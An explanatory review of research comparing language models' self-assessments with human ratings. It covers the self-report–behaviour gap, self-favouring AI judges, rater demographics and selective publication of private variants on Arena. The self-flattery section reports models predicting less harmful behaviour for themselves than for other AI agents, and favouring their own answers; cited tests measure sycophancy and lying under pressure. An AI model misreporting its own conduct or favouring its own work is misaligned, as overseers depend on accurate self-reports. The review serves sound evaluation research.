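Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' self-reports with human ratings of their responses, a comparison that ACAT's public data don't allow. He chose the models, the questions and the responses for people to rate, so contributors couldn't skew the sample by submitting only striking sessions. He also registered his plan before collecting data and listed his departures from it.

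Earlier studies had given language models personality tests designed for people and found that the answers predicted the models' behaviour poorly. The tests may have been the problem, since a question about enjoying parties may have little to do with how a chatbot behaves. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. He gave each item to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times per model, starting a new conversation each time.

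The answers were very consistent, and the test was reliable by the usual standards for questionnaires. Contreras found five groups of items on which models' answers tended to rise and fall together, and he treated each group as a trait. When he split the data in half, the same five groups appeared in both halves.

To see how the models behaved, he wrote 20 ordinary user requests and had each model answer every request five times, which produced 2,500 responses. He recruited 151 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and they rated 300 of the responses on the five traits. A typical model received 37 ratings. Three AI models also each rated all the responses except those from their own developer's models.

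For each trait, Contreras then calculated how closely self-report, human ratings and AI judges' ratings were correlated across the 25 models.

| Trait | High scorers tend to | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapt to the user and engage | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | stay in scope, withhold judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
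| Guardedness | refuse ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | give original, confident opinions | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | add disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| **Mean** | | **0.09** | **0.13** | **0.51** |

On average, self-reports barely correlated with the human ratings. The confidence interval for the mean correlation runs from −0.07 to 0.18, so a moderate average relationship is unlikely. Noise in the human ratings could lower these correlations, but not enough to explain the result. Contreras estimated that the ratings were consistent enough to allow maximum correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. Agreement between people and AI judges was 0.51, which would be hard to explain if the ratings were mostly noise.

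Guardedness is the clearest case because people rated it more consistently than any other trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is about 71% of the highest value possible given the measurement noise, but its confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimated that he would need about 50 models to confirm a correlation of this size. Models that called themselves verbose did not reliably write more words (correlation 0.12). They may have been describing a habit of adding unrequested material, which is closer to what the items covered.

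For responsiveness, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Datasets that use AI judges in place of people could therefore make models' self-reports look more accurate than human ratings would. Contreras considers this difference suggestive rather than established, since it rests on one statistical test with a p-value of 0.04 and 25 models.

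Twenty-five models is a small sample for correlations, and several of them came from the same developers and probably shared training data and methods. All the raters were recruited through one site and came from countries where English is the main language, so other people might have rated the same responses differently. The study used only 20 requests, and people rated fewer than an eighth of the responses. Contreras also notes that a questionnaire and an open-ended chat are different situations. When he asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the new ranking of the models was unrelated to the original one.

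These correlations concern the order of the models, so they don't show whether models overrate themselves on average. Suppose five chatbots all give themselves 80, and people give them 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90. The mean gap is zero, but the self-ratings are useless for telling the chatbots apart. If people rated each chatbot 20 points lower, the mean gap would be +20, and the self-ratings still wouldn't help tell them apart.

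*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compares how altruistic models say they are with how altruistically they behave in a test, both on a percentage scale. On average, models rated themselves 11.9 points higher than their behaviour scored, with individual gaps ranging from −17.3 to +33.0. About 75% of the models overrated themselves by more than 5 points, 21% were within 5 points, and 4% underrated themselves. The study uses measured behaviour rather than human ratings, and it covers only one trait, which most models can be expected to claim.

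### Predicting specific behaviour

A model might correctly predict that it is more likely to give in to a user's objections about law than about arithmetic, yet be unable to compare itself with other models. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested 12 models for this kind of self-knowledge, using nine existing tests of behaviours including sycophancy, demographic bias and lying under pressure.

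The researchers divided each test into situations and measured how often each model showed the tested behavior in each one. In the sycophancy test, for example, the situations were school and university subjects, and the behavior was abandoning a correct answer when the user objected. The researchers then asked each model to predict its own rates. A high correlation between the predicted and measured rates meant that the model tended to predict higher rates for the situations in which it showed the behavior more often.

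The researchers also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has special knowledge of itself, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about agents in general.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
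| Its own results in other situations, asked about itself | 0.19 |
| The exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions, other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own did. The newest and largest models were no better at describing themselves than smaller ones. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models describe themselves by applying a general theory of how AI assistants behave.

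The last row of the table needs careful interpretation. On some tests, models behave alike, so other models' behaviour is a good guide to how any one model will behave, and little of that behaviour is specific to it. On other tests, such as those in which models must follow a company's policy while using software, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model, but self-predictions were still weak. Those predictions were based on only the start of a long task, which may have made prediction unusually hard.

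Models do better when they assess an answer they have just given. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks, including coding, mathematics and translation. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other qualities, such as the effort the task required and its own ability to do the task. The researchers then checked how well each rating distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

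Their measure is the chance that a rating would correctly order a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. Confidence was usually not the best rating. The best single rating beat it on standard tasks by an average of 10.1 percentage points for proprietary models and 8.4 for open-source models, and on hard tasks by 6.7 and 8.9 points. Some of this advantage may come from picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results, but effort and ability were fairly consistently the best. Effort ratings were also less over-optimistic than confidence ratings.

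This result is compatible with the other two studies because the questions differed. Contreras asked models about their general habits, and Blandfort and Pawar asked them to predict rates of behaviour, while Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked about one finished answer that was either right or wrong. An open dataset of self-assessments collected after each conversation might therefore contain more useful information than a dataset of chatbots' statements about how truthful they generally are. However, correctness on a test is not the same as a human rating, and conversations about tenancy law or grief rarely have a set of correct answers to check against.

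### Whether a gap shows self-flattery

A chatbot that rates itself higher than humans rate it may favour itself, or it may score all chatbots generously. Researchers can separate the two explanations by asking it to score other systems' answers too. In the earlier example, the chatbot gave itself 88 for honesty and the volunteer gave it 65. If the chatbot gave 86 to another system's answer that the volunteer also scored at 65, then 21 of the 23 points would come from general leniency and 2 from favouring itself.

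Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, applied this idea to nine models. Each model answered 596 requests, for a total of 5,364 answers, and three trained people scored every answer on up to six qualities, including helpfulness and completeness. The nine models then scored the same answers. In simplified form, the researchers assumed that

model's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *s*

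where *a* is the model's general leniency, *b* is how closely it follows the human scores, and *s* is a bonus that it adds only to its own answers. For example, if *a* is 0, *b* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.25, an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.40 from the model if another system wrote it and 0.65 if the model wrote it itself. (The full version also allows a bonus for other models from the same developer.)

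The bonus was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B. Leniency was much more widespread than self-favouring, and the average scores that models gave one another were mostly between 0.90 and the maximum of 1.0. Because of this leniency, a dataset that recorded only self-assessments and human ratings could show a large positive gap between them for a model with no bias towards itself.

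Even when a model does prefer its own answers, the reason may be that it can't tell which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, studied cases where an AI judge compared its own answer with a better one from another model. Earlier studies had treated a judge's vote for its own answer as favouritism. But if the judge got a question wrong, the question was probably hard for it, and it might choose between the answers at random or for superficial reasons.

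As a control, the researchers replaced the judge's own answer with an equally wrong or inferior answer from a different model. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, its votes for its own answer were not evidence of favouritism. The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and nine sets of questions. On average, the judges' uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In 44% of the experiments, the remaining self-preference was zero or negative. The 89.6% figure calls for some caution because the paper's abstract gives the same number for a different quantity, the share of total self-preference found in the examples that remained statistically significant.

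Subtracting the control changed which model appeared more biased towards its own answers. On a set of everyday requests, the smallest Qwen 2.5 model had a 49.8% average probability of choosing its own inferior answer, which is close to chance. A much larger Qwen model chose its own inferior answer only 22.3% of the time. Subtracting the control left −0.2 points for the smallest model and 11.9 points for the larger one, so only the larger model favoured itself.

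Both of these studies are about judging answers, which is different from a chatbot rating its own honesty. Blandfort and Pawar provide the closest test of such self-ratings. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The questions were otherwise the same, so neither strict human raters nor general leniency towards AI can explain the difference. This is fairly strong evidence that models flatter themselves about harmful behaviour. But the 15 points are a difference between two predictions by the same model, so a researcher could not subtract them from the gap between self-ratings and human ratings to find out how much of that gap is self-flattery.

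## How much do results depend on which people do the rating?

If someone else had rated the tenancy volunteer's session and given the chatbot 80 for honesty instead of 65, the gap would have been 8 points instead of 23, with no change in the chatbot. Such differences matter little if they average out across raters, but they won't average out if volunteers judge differently from everyone else.

No published study seems to have compared groups of raters in an open self-assessment dataset. Most of the evidence again comes from votes between two AI outputs. These votes show which models different groups prefer, but little about how strictly each group would rate on a 100-point scale.

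### How volunteers differ from the public

People who rate AI systems for free tend to be interested in AI. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's equivalent of Arena, reports that the site's users skew towards people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that promotion through educational institutions has reinforced this. It also warns that visitors may type short prompts to test the models, whereas everyday users are trying to get something done. A chatbot can be good at riddles and bad at writing a long letter to a landlord, so raters' prompts affect their ratings even if they have the same standards as everyone else.

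Results also depend on which languages the raters use. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024, about 57% of them on English prompts. A model that writes poor Polish would have lost few votes for it. Arena does not disclose its voters' ages or education (*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, 2025), so outsiders can't check how far voters differ from the public in those respects.

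Raters' skills affect what they notice. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) describes a public site where people compare 3D objects that AI systems generated from pictures. One system's output scored 78 rating points higher in a vivid display format than as a mesh, the network of polygons that animators and game developers usually need. A 78-point lead is enough to win about 61% of direct comparisons. Professionals might have voted differently, although Ebert's evidence about what the site's users say they want is anecdotal. In the tenancy example, a volunteer who knew no law could have missed the invented statute and rated the chatbot higher, narrowing the gap.

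### When a few people supply most of the ratings

Suppose 20 people rate a chatbot that always gives itself 80. Eighteen of them rate one session each and give it 70. The other two are enthusiastic testers who rate 41 sessions each and give it 50 every time.

| Raters | Sessions each | Total sessions | Human rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 occasional raters | 1 | 18 | 70 | +10 |
| 2 frequent raters | 41 | 82 | 50 | +30 |
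| **Mean, counting each session once** | | | **53.6** | **+26.4** |
| **Mean, counting each person once** | | | **68** | **+12** |

Two of the 20 raters more than doubled the published gap. The 100 sessions also make the result look more reliable than it is. If raters differ in strictness, how much this affects the average depends on the sum of each rater's squared share of the sessions. Here that sum is 2 × 0.41² + 18 × 0.01², or about 0.34, so the dataset averages out differences in strictness about as well as three raters with equal shares would.

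Frequent raters distort an average only if they judge differently from the others. Chen and colleagues found that the most active 1% of Arena voters cast 22% of the votes studied, but excluding those voters only lowered the share of "both are bad" votes from 17.1% to 16.7%.

On 3D Arena, 8,096 users had cast 123,243 votes by May 2025, with a mean of 15.2 votes per user and a median of 8. About 62% of users had cast 10 votes or fewer, 35% between 11 and 50, and 3.7% more than 50. Ebert concludes that the votes are not concentrated among a few "super voters", but he doesn't report what share the heaviest users cast. His figures imply that the roughly 300 people with more than 50 votes cast between 12% and about 65% of the total. The less active half of users cast at most 8 votes each, which is no more than 26% of the total.

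Counting each person once requires knowing which ratings came from the same person. Arena's public log identifies voters by a code derived from their network address, so several people in an office may appear as one voter, and one person with a phone and a laptop may appear as two. Dishonest raters can exploit this to pose as several people.

### Raters who become harsher

People who keep rating may also change their standards. Chen and colleagues looked only at pairs of models with fixed versions, so any change in the votes had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site. Within a pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

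The increase also appeared when the researchers compared voters' later votes with their earlier ones. Newcomers who arrived later were also more likely to reject both answers in their first recorded vote. Within any one month, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than votes from less experienced people. Changes in the website and in the measured features of the prompts explained little of the trend. Chen and colleagues think that people's expectations rose as they got used to better AI, though the researchers had no record of which other systems each voter had used.

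Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. Voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model at about the same rate throughout 2024. Arena's ranking is therefore fairly well protected from rising standards, but a rating out of 100 probably isn't, because it depends on what the rater considers good enough. As raters' standards rise, the gap grows even if the chatbot stays the same.

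### HUMAINE's recruited raters

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, tried to avoid the problems of volunteer voting by recruiting raters from specific groups. For their project, HUMAINE, they paid 23,404 people in the US and UK, recruited through Prolific, to compare 28 models. They aimed for similar numbers of comparisons in each of 22 groups, or strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK.

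Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once. Conversations had to last at least three turns, and the median was six. An AI monitor warned people who made little effort, and the researchers removed those who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample. Participants then chose the better model, or a tie, on five questions: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and overall quality. The dataset has 119,890 of these judgements, five for each comparison. That is about one comparison per participant, so frequent raters are unlikely to dominate the results.

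To rank the models, the researchers extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

η (eta) is model A's advantage over model B for a particular rater, and ν (nu) reflects how readily people call a tie on that question. Z is the sum of the three numerators, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the models are equally good (η = 0) and ν is 0.5, each model wins 40% of comparisons and the other 20% are ties.

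An AI model's advantage over others depends on who is rating. Each AI model has a general skill rating, plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. These come from a hierarchical statistical model, which estimates all the groups together and pulls a group's adjustment towards the average unless the group's votes clearly support a difference. For the final ranking, the researchers weighted the adjustments by each group's share of the census population. An AI model that appeals mainly to young people therefore doesn't rank higher just because the sample contains too many of them.

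Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model, but the order of the others depended on who was rating. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. A site with mostly young voters could have ranked it first overall.

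Some of these shifts may mean little, because many of the lower-ranked models had scores too close to tell apart, and a small difference in votes could move a model several places. The statistical model also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add up. Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption on tie rates and found that it worked well for age and politics in the US but poorly for politics and ethnicity in the UK, where some combinations had very few raters.

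Raters called a tie in only 10% of comparisons when asked which model was better overall, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been about equally trustworthy, or ordinary conversations may not have given raters enough evidence to judge. Most of the conversations were requests for information, and people can't easily tell whether a plausible answer is honest. This is a problem for self-assessment datasets, which often ask about such qualities. A rater who has seen no evidence either way must still pick a number from 0 to 100, and that number may depend more on her general opinion of AI than on the session.

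All three HUMAINE researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and so benefits if people distrust volunteer votes. They released their data, so others can check the analysis. But they compared groups within their own panel and did not test whether the panel as a whole judges differently from Arena's voters. The strata cover only two countries and leave out education, gender and income.

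Prolific's panel also consists of people who chose to sign up. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that gives voting advice, recruited 331 Germans through Prolific. Of these, 88% had used Germany's main voting-advice website, compared with an estimated 37% of eligible voters. The participants also leaned further left than the public. Weighting by age, ethnicity and party wouldn't necessarily correct for an unusual interest in politics or in trying out websites.

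### Groups that prefer opposite models

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, examined how often groups disagree about which of two models is better. They took about 37,000 Arena votes from 2025 on 23 models and grouped them by whether the prompt was in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. For each pair of models, they calculated a reversal rate, which is the chance that two randomly drawn votes come from language groups whose majorities favour opposite models. The rate was between 42% and 47% in the five most disputed pairs.

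These numbers can make the disagreement look larger than it is. In the most disputed pair, most of the 54 English-language votes favoured Claude Opus 4, while majorities in each of the other three languages (32 votes in total) favoured Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reversal rate is 2 × (54/86) × (32/86), or 47%. It can't exceed 50%, and it doesn't depend on the size of each majority, so a group that splits 51 to 49 counts as much as one that splits 90 to 10.

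The 32 votes also came from three small groups: 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese. If every language group were evenly split, chance would decide each group's majority, and the three smaller groups would all oppose the English one in about one pair out of eight. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so five such cases could easily be due to chance.

Khalaf and colleagues have better evidence that some of the differences are real. They used a maximal lottery, which picks a model at random, with probabilities set so that no single model would beat the pick more than half the time on average. When they pooled all the votes, the lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then changed the probabilities to give the worst-served language group the best result they could, which spread the picks over several models. This raised the worst-served group's win rate even in votes they had set aside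 for testing. Noise alone would be unlikely to produce that improvement, although spreading the picks also makes the method less sensitive to noise.

### Contributors' confidence in their own ability

People's opinions of their own skills may affect what they rate and how long they keep contributing. Gao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese platform that attracted more than 10,000 contributors in six months in *Cognitive Bias and Reassignment*. Contributors picked a task, wrote a question for AI models, and chose the best of three answers or wrote their own if none was good enough. Expert reviewers then judged each submission, and contributors earned a reward for those accepted.

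Contributors often favoured tasks they did badly at. People with doctorates made up 82% of the participants in one reasoning task, compared with an average of 14% across tasks. Reviewers accepted 43% of their submissions to that task, compared with 51% overall. Gao and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence and claim that the resulting failures made people less willing to continue.

The study does not establish either point. The researchers inferred confidence from people's choice of tasks, but contributors may have picked a task because it was interesting or paid well. The researchers reported no measure of willingness to continue, and observed that many people kept submitting to tasks they were bad at, apparently undeterred by rejections. The analysis covered only 371 people who had each submitted at least 30 entries, so it left out anyone who gave up early.

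The paper also states that assigning people to more suitable tasks raised their acceptance rate by 36%. But that figure matches the relative improvement in a language model's accuracy at pairing people with tasks, which rose from 0.450 to 0.611. The researchers had not yet tested the method on the live platform.

The median acceptance rate was about 70% for contributors with a high school education and 45% for those with a bachelor's degree, so formal education was a poor guide to the quality of someone's work. Enthusiasm was also a poor guide. Volunteers for a self-assessment dataset may likewise choose topics they wrongly believe they understand and miss the chatbot's mistakes.

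### When volunteers are the right raters

Volunteers may be a better choice than the general public if the maintainers want to know what heavy users of chatbots think. In the German sample, 26% of people had little or no experience with chatbots, and their ratings might be a poor guide to how a chatbot performs for someone who uses it all day. It is legitimate to target heavy users if the maintainers state that they are doing so and don't present the result as the view of the public.

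Counting every session once could also be reasonable for this target, since heavy users have more conversations. But the number of sessions a person submits may be a poor measure of how much she uses chatbots. For example, the two testers with 41 sessions each might use the chatbot only to test it.

The argument also assumes that volunteers rate like heavy users, and *compar:IA* gives reason to doubt that. Companies can get closer to ordinary use by asking for feedback inside the product, as OpenAI does when it asks ChatGPT users which of two answers they prefer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that this takes users little extra effort, but that they have no obligation to judge carefully or consistently. The company also can't easily check them with the usual methods, such as including questions with known answers. Maintainers of an open dataset could at least ask contributors how often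 they use chatbots and whether a session began as real work or as a test.

### How the raters move the gap

Raters who are equally strict with every chatbot don't change the order of the gaps. But if groups of raters have different favourites, as in HUMAINE, changing the raters can reverse it. In the invented example below, chatbot P always gives itself 85 and chatbot Q always gives itself 80.

| Raters | Rating of P | Rating of Q | Gap for P | Gap for Q |
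|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 75 | 65 | +10 | +15 |
| 35 and over | 60 | 70 | +25 | +10 |
| **Mix with 80% under 35** | **72** | **66** | **+13** | **+14** |
| **Mix with 40% under 35** | **66** | **68** | **+19** | **+12** |

P appears slightly better than Q at judging itself when most raters are young, but clearly worse when most are older, even though the chatbots' self-assessments and the individual raters' opinions haven't changed.

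A researcher can measure how much results depend on the raters by asking two groups to rate the same saved sessions. If one group's mean rating is 70 and the other's is 62, the gap between the AI's self-assessments and the human ratings differs by 8 points between the groups. That difference must come from the raters, because the self-assessments are identical. Open datasets rarely allow this comparison, since contributors usually rate only their own sessions.

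## What happens when developers and maintainers choose which results stay public?

Even if everyone rated chatbots by the same standard, the published figures would depend on which results developers and maintainers keep public. A developer can test several variants of a model and publish only the best score, a practice called selective publication. Maintainers can stop collecting data on a model or remove the model. The evidence on both practices again comes from leaderboards, mainly Arena.

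### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer tests two identical variants, and chance makes each score either 5 points too high or 5 points too low, with equal probability. The developer publishes the higher score. It is too low only if both scores are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. On average, the published score is 2.5 points too high (0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 5), although neither test was biased.

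The random error in a real score can be any size, and the standard error is its typical size. The table below assumes identical variants, a standard error of 5 points and independent, bell-shaped errors.

| Variants tested | Average excess in the best score | Chance that the best score is at least 10 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4% |
| 10 | 7.7 | 21% |
| 27 | 10.0 | 46% |
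| 50 | 11.2 | 68% |

A single score stays below the 10-point mark about 98% of the time. Multiplying 50 such chances together gives about a 32% chance that all 50 scores stay below it. The average excess grows slowly after the first few variants. It is proportional to the standard error, so four times as many votes per variant would halve the average excess.

The developer gains less if the variants' errors are similar. On a benchmark with fixed questions, closely related models tend to fail on the same ones, so their scores rise and fall together. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how large a lead over a rival must be to be statistically significant after a developer has picked the best of 27 variants. The required lead was the same as for 5 to 19 independent variants, depending on how similar the 27 were. On Arena,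 visitors ask each variant different questions, so the errors are probably closer to independent.

Outsiders can't easily tell how similar a developer's variants are. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on two benchmarks. The typical correlation between two versions was about 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores, which is how the leaderboard they were studying ranks models. The smaller benchmark contributed most of the random error, and the versions agreed less on it. The estimate rose to 0.92 when the researchers treated whole subjects in the larger benchmark, rather than single questions, as the random sample.

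A ranking can also be unreliable even when developers hide no variants. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed questions, Yang and Chen examined 394 cases where one developer's model ranked directly above another's. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tested only one variant.

### Better variants and lucky scores

Variants usually differ in quality, so a developer who picks the highest score may be picking a better model as well as a lucky result. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and each measured score has a standard error of 5. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(12² + 5²), or 13. The highest of ten scores will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, or 20 points.

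Part of that lead is real. On average, the real share equals the true scores' share of the total variance, 144/169, or about 85%.

| Variants tested | Lead of the best score over the average variant | Real | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 identical | 7.7 | 0 | 7.7 |
| 10 different | 20.0 | 17.0 | 3.0 |
| 50 identical | 11.2 | 0 | 11.2 |
| 50 different | 29.2 | 24.9 | 4.3 |

Luck contributes less when the variants differ in quality, because the highest score is then more likely to belong to a better model. Points gained by luck are an error for any purpose, but whether points from real differences are also an error depends on the target population. For someone choosing a chatbot, the extra 17 points belong in the score if the developer releases its best variant, because that is the model she can use. But the scores would mislead someone comparing how good two developers' models typically are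 if one developer tested ten variants and the other tested one.

### Private testing on Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Singh, Nan and colleagues studied how much these choices affect Arena's ranking. They combined public vote records, leaderboard snapshots and data that Arena had shared with Cohere, an AI developer. Together, these covered about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers.

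Arena's public data leave out private tests, so the researchers wrote a script that visited the site from January to March 2025. It ran 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models who they were. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard leading up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. They found another 16 Meta variants on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found no private variants from academic labs.

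These counts rely on how the models identified themselves. Several Meta variants did so only once or twice, and models belonging to Arena said they were ChatGPT. The researchers could also have missed variants, since they sampled only about 150 battles a day and failed to identify 14 private models. But Arena did not dispute the count for Meta in its published reply. The news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Arena confirmed it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release.

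Singh and colleagues call this testing an undisclosed practice that benefited a few favoured companies. Arena answers that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer may submit as many variants as its capacity allows, and that large labs submit more because they build more. But visitors can't learn from the policy how many variants a developer tested before publishing a particular score.

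Singh and colleagues had an interest in the outcome. They submitted Cohere's models to Arena, where they compete with Meta's and Google's, and noticed the private testing and uneven sampling through their own submissions. Arena says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Arena also has an interest, since its reputation depends on people trusting the ranking.

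### The size of the simulated gain

The researchers couldn't see the private variants' scores, so they simulated the benefit of testing more of them. A summary box in the paper's preprint gives a gain of about 100 points with 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points with 20. The 50-point figure appears to be the intended one, since an appendix repeats it. The abstract of the conference version gives neither figure.

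Arena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. The arithmetic supports this. A 50-point gain from 20 variants requires measured scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a 100-point gain from 10 variants requires about 65. Neither side has published how much the scores of a real developer's private variants differ.

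Arena also says the simulation drew scores from a bell curve instead of using the Bradley-Terry model. The preprint describes fitting that model to simulated votes, so the researchers may have revised the simulation after Arena's criticism. Either method would give a large gain if the variants' true scores were far apart.

In its own simulation, which used identical variants and real data from the site, Arena found that the best of 50 variants, each with 3,000 votes, would score about 11 points too high. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues estimate nearly 18 points for the same case. They calculate that a model with *n* votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 347/√*n* points, which is 6.3 for 3,000 votes. They then multiply this by √(2 ln 50), or 2.8, where ln is the natural logarithm. That multiplier is an approximation that is too high for 50 variants. The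 exact value is about 2.25, which gives 14 points.

The two sides therefore roughly agree on the effect of luck alone, and disagree mostly about cases where the variants' true scores differ. In another example from the appendix, the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the researchers put the bias at about 56 points. With the exact multiplier, the best score would be about 47 points above the average variant's, with 43 points coming from a real difference and 4 from luck. Singh and colleagues count the whole lead as bias, while Arena counts only the luck and argues that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Arena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers suit their models to people's preferences.

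### Two live tests

Singh and colleagues also tested the practice on Arena itself. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena they were identical. They also submitted two variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B that had both done well in internal tests. The numbers in brackets below are the margins of error on either side of each score.

| Models submitted | Lower score | Higher score | Other models ranked between them |
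|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 4 |
| Two variants of Aya Vision 32B | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 9 |

Arena, which gives the lower score as 1054, replied that the intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the scores are not meaningfully different. If these are the usual 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical copies would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. So Arena is right that the difference is ordinary random variation.

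But random variation alone can raise a developer's ranking. If Cohere had published only the copy that scored 1069, its model would have ranked four places higher without being any better. On average, the higher of two such scores is about 6 points too high.

The result for the 32B variants is harder to attribute to chance. Their intervals overlap slightly, but their scores differ by 38 points, and the margin of error for that difference is about 34. Arena's voters probably preferred one variant, though the evidence is only just significant. By publishing that variant, Cohere would have gained a higher score, mostly because voters preferred it and perhaps partly by chance.

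### What fresh votes can fix

Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release, and it argues that this soon removes the bias. The argument is sound for scores that were high by chance. Suppose a model's true score is 1200, but the developer chose it because it scored 1211 after 3,000 private votes. The new votes weren't used to choose the model, so they will average out at about 1200. If Arena combines 3,000 new votes with the old ones, the expected excess falls from 11 points to about 5.5, and after 27,000 new votes it is about 1. If Arena discarded the private votes at release, the expected excess would disappear immediately, though the score would be less precise at first.

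The bias is therefore greatest when a new model first appears on the leaderboard, which may also be when it gets the most publicity. In its reply, Arena promised to label some scores provisional until enough new votes arrived. Fresh votes reduce the bias only if the developer releases the same version it tested, an issue that became controversial with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

Collecting fresh votes does not recover the results that a developer never published. Suppose two developers' variants are equally good on average, with the spread used earlier, but one developer tests 27 variants and the other tests one. The first developer's published model will on average be about 22 points better, enough to win about 53% of direct comparisons, and the lead will persist in fresh votes. Visitors may conclude that the first developer generally builds better models, when it only tested more variants.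 Singh and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which a developer whose models were weaker on average outranked a stronger rival by testing several and publishing the best.

If a developer tests ten variants, dislikes all the scores and releases none of them, Arena has no public model to collect votes on. An analyst who used the leaderboard to study how often new training methods succeed would miss these failures. Arena says it has always published results only for publicly available models, so it does not claim that its leaderboard covers unreleased variants.

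### Unequal sampling

Arena also influences the results by choosing how often each model appears. In the sample Singh and colleagues analyzed, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with up to 3.3% for a model from Reka, a start-up.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. OpenAI's figure comes from a single day on which one of its models appeared in 34 of 100 sampled battles. The highest of many noisy daily shares, like the best of many scores, tends to be too high. Google and OpenAI also had many more models in the sample than Reka, which gave them more chances at a high share. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

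Showing a model more often does not in itself raise its score. The vote weights that Chiang and colleagues describe should prevent frequently shown pairs from dominating the ranking, but they can't make up for missing information. A score based on 300 votes has a standard error of about 20 points, compared with about 6 for a score based on 3,000.

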